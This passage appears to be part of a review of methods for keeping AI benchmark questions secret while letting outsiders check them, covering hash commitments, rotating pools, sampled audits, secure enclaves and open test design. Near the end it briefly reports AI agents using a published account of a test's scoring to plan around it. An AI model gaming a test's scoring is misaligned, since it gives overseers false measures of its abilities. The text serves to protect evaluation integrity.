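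Readers need to know that the released exam is the one the models took, because an organiser could otherwise change an embarrassing question or answer afterwards. A cryptographic commitment lets them detect such changes. Before the exam, the organiser puts the questions, answers and grading script in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's hash. After the exam, it releases the whole file. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and if it matches, the file has not changed, because it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box that the sender has handed over. The sender can no longer change the contents, and the recipient can't see them until the sender provides the key.

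The random string stops people from guessing the contents. An answer key for ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible versions, so without the string a developer could hash them all and see which one matched.

A hash commitment can't show that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them. An organiser could also commit to several exams and open only the one that produced the result it wanted. To prevent this, it should announce in advance which commitment belongs to which exam. It should also publish the models' responses, because the commitment doesn't prove anything about how the models performed.

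A sealed exam needs to stay secret only until every model has taken it, so it matters much less if a developer logs the questions. But a model released a month later can't fairly take the published exam, and a new exam may be easier or harder, which makes progress difficult to track. Writing new exams is also expensive. At GSM1k's cost of about $150 per question, four 200-question exams a year would cost $120,000, and questions that challenge frontier models would cost far more than school arithmetic questions.

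A rotating pool makes scores easier to compare over time. If the evaluator replaces 200 of 1,000 questions each round, 80% carry over to the next, but each question must stay secret for five rounds. Outside reviewers also add some risk. If 20 people can read the whole pool and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Giving each reviewer only 50 questions would limit any one leak to 5% of the pool.

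Delayed release eventually gives evaluators much of the reputation that comes from a published test. But outsiders' corrections may arrive too late to affect a purchase or a decision to release a model. Outsiders took about six months to report the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, and developers could replace the models tested on a sealed exam in that time. Delayed release is also unsuitable for questions about making weapons, because they remain dangerous to publish.

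### Auditing a sample of a secret test

Rajore and colleagues propose showing an auditor a random sample of a test that has to stay secret. The evaluator first makes a separate commitment to each question and its answer. The auditor then picks questions at random, and the evaluator reveals only those. Because the commitments come first, the evaluator can't replace a bad question after learning which ones the auditor chose.

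If only a fraction α of the questions are sound, the probability that a random sample of n contains no faulty ones is about:

αⁿ

If 95% of the questions are sound, the probability of finding no faults in a sample of 100 is 0.006. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of the test is sound.

Requiring a sample with no faulty questions is too strict. A test with 2% faulty questions would fail about 87% of the time, so an estimated error rate would be more useful for the auditor to publish. A much smaller sample is enough to detect a bad test. If 40% of the answers were wrong, ten random questions would include at least one wrong answer more than 99% of the time. An audit of that size would cost little and reveal hardly any of the test, provided that the auditor could recognise a wrong answer.

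An evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and then use a different one on the models. An enclave can prevent this by checking that the questions it receives match the commitments the auditor saw. Without an enclave, the evaluator would need a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

### What school exams and face recognition show

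In the simplest arrangement, which Truong and colleagues favour, the evaluator keeps the test's content secret and publishes its design. This requires no special hardware or cryptography, but the evaluator should also publish evidence that the scores mean what it claims they mean.

Their best example of an open design is the SAT. The College Board publishes detailed specifications, the reasons behind them, and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Universities can therefore find out whether the scores are useful to them without seeing the secret questions. An AI evaluator could similarly check whether scores on a secret coding test predict how often programmers accept a model's work.

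Students who take the SAT forget most of what they read and can't easily share a whole exam, while an AI developer's server could record every test question exactly. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI evaluators need to guard their questions even more strictly than the College Board does, and to keep replacing them.

Vendors in NIST's face-recognition test submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on its own secret images, so the images don't have to pass through the vendors' servers. Frontier developers rarely hand over their models, so an AI evaluator that copied NIST's publication rules would still lack NIST's main protection against leaks. An enclave could provide nearly the same protection.

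NIST is also a government institute with no commercial stake in the results, so people may trust it for reasons largely unrelated to how open its test design is. Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests, but their case for open design rests on reasoning and precedent. They report no experiment showing that outsiders trust results more or find more errors when an evaluator publishes its design.

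They also recommend hiding the scoring thresholds, which makes sense after OpenAI's agents used a published account of ExploitGym's scoring to plan around it. But ISED advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results, and readers can't do that without knowing roughly what earns a mark.

### Comparing and combining the four

| Arrangement | Leakage | Outside checking | Cost to the evaluator | Evidence so far |
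|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Low, if the chips, code and attestation are trustworthy | Can prove which test and program ran, but doesn't reveal the questions | Little extra computing, but a lot of legal work and code review | A rehearsal with public data in 2024 and a pilot with one small model in 2026 |
| Questions with random answers | Questions are public; true answers are partly hidden | Anyone can run the test and find some errors in the key | Rewriting questions, and more of them for the same precision | Experiments with deliberate contamination |
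| Release after use | Low for a single sitting; higher for a rotating pool | Full, but only after the results | New questions for every round | Mainly proposals; commitments are an established technique |
| Secret content with open design | Depends on who runs the model | Outsiders can check the reasoning but not the questions | Low for documentation, higher for validation studies | Long use in school exams and face recognition, under different conditions |

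An evaluator can combine several of these methods. It could publish its design and a commitment to the questions, let an auditor check a random sample, run the test in an enclave, and release questions as it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that the models had answered the retired questions, and developers would have little chance to train on questions still in use.

Few evaluators could afford all of this for every model. Commitments cost almost nothing and don't need a developer's cooperation, so any evaluator with a withheld test could start using them now. An enclave needs the developer's agreement and engineers, and the evaluator may have to wait for the technology to work with larger models.
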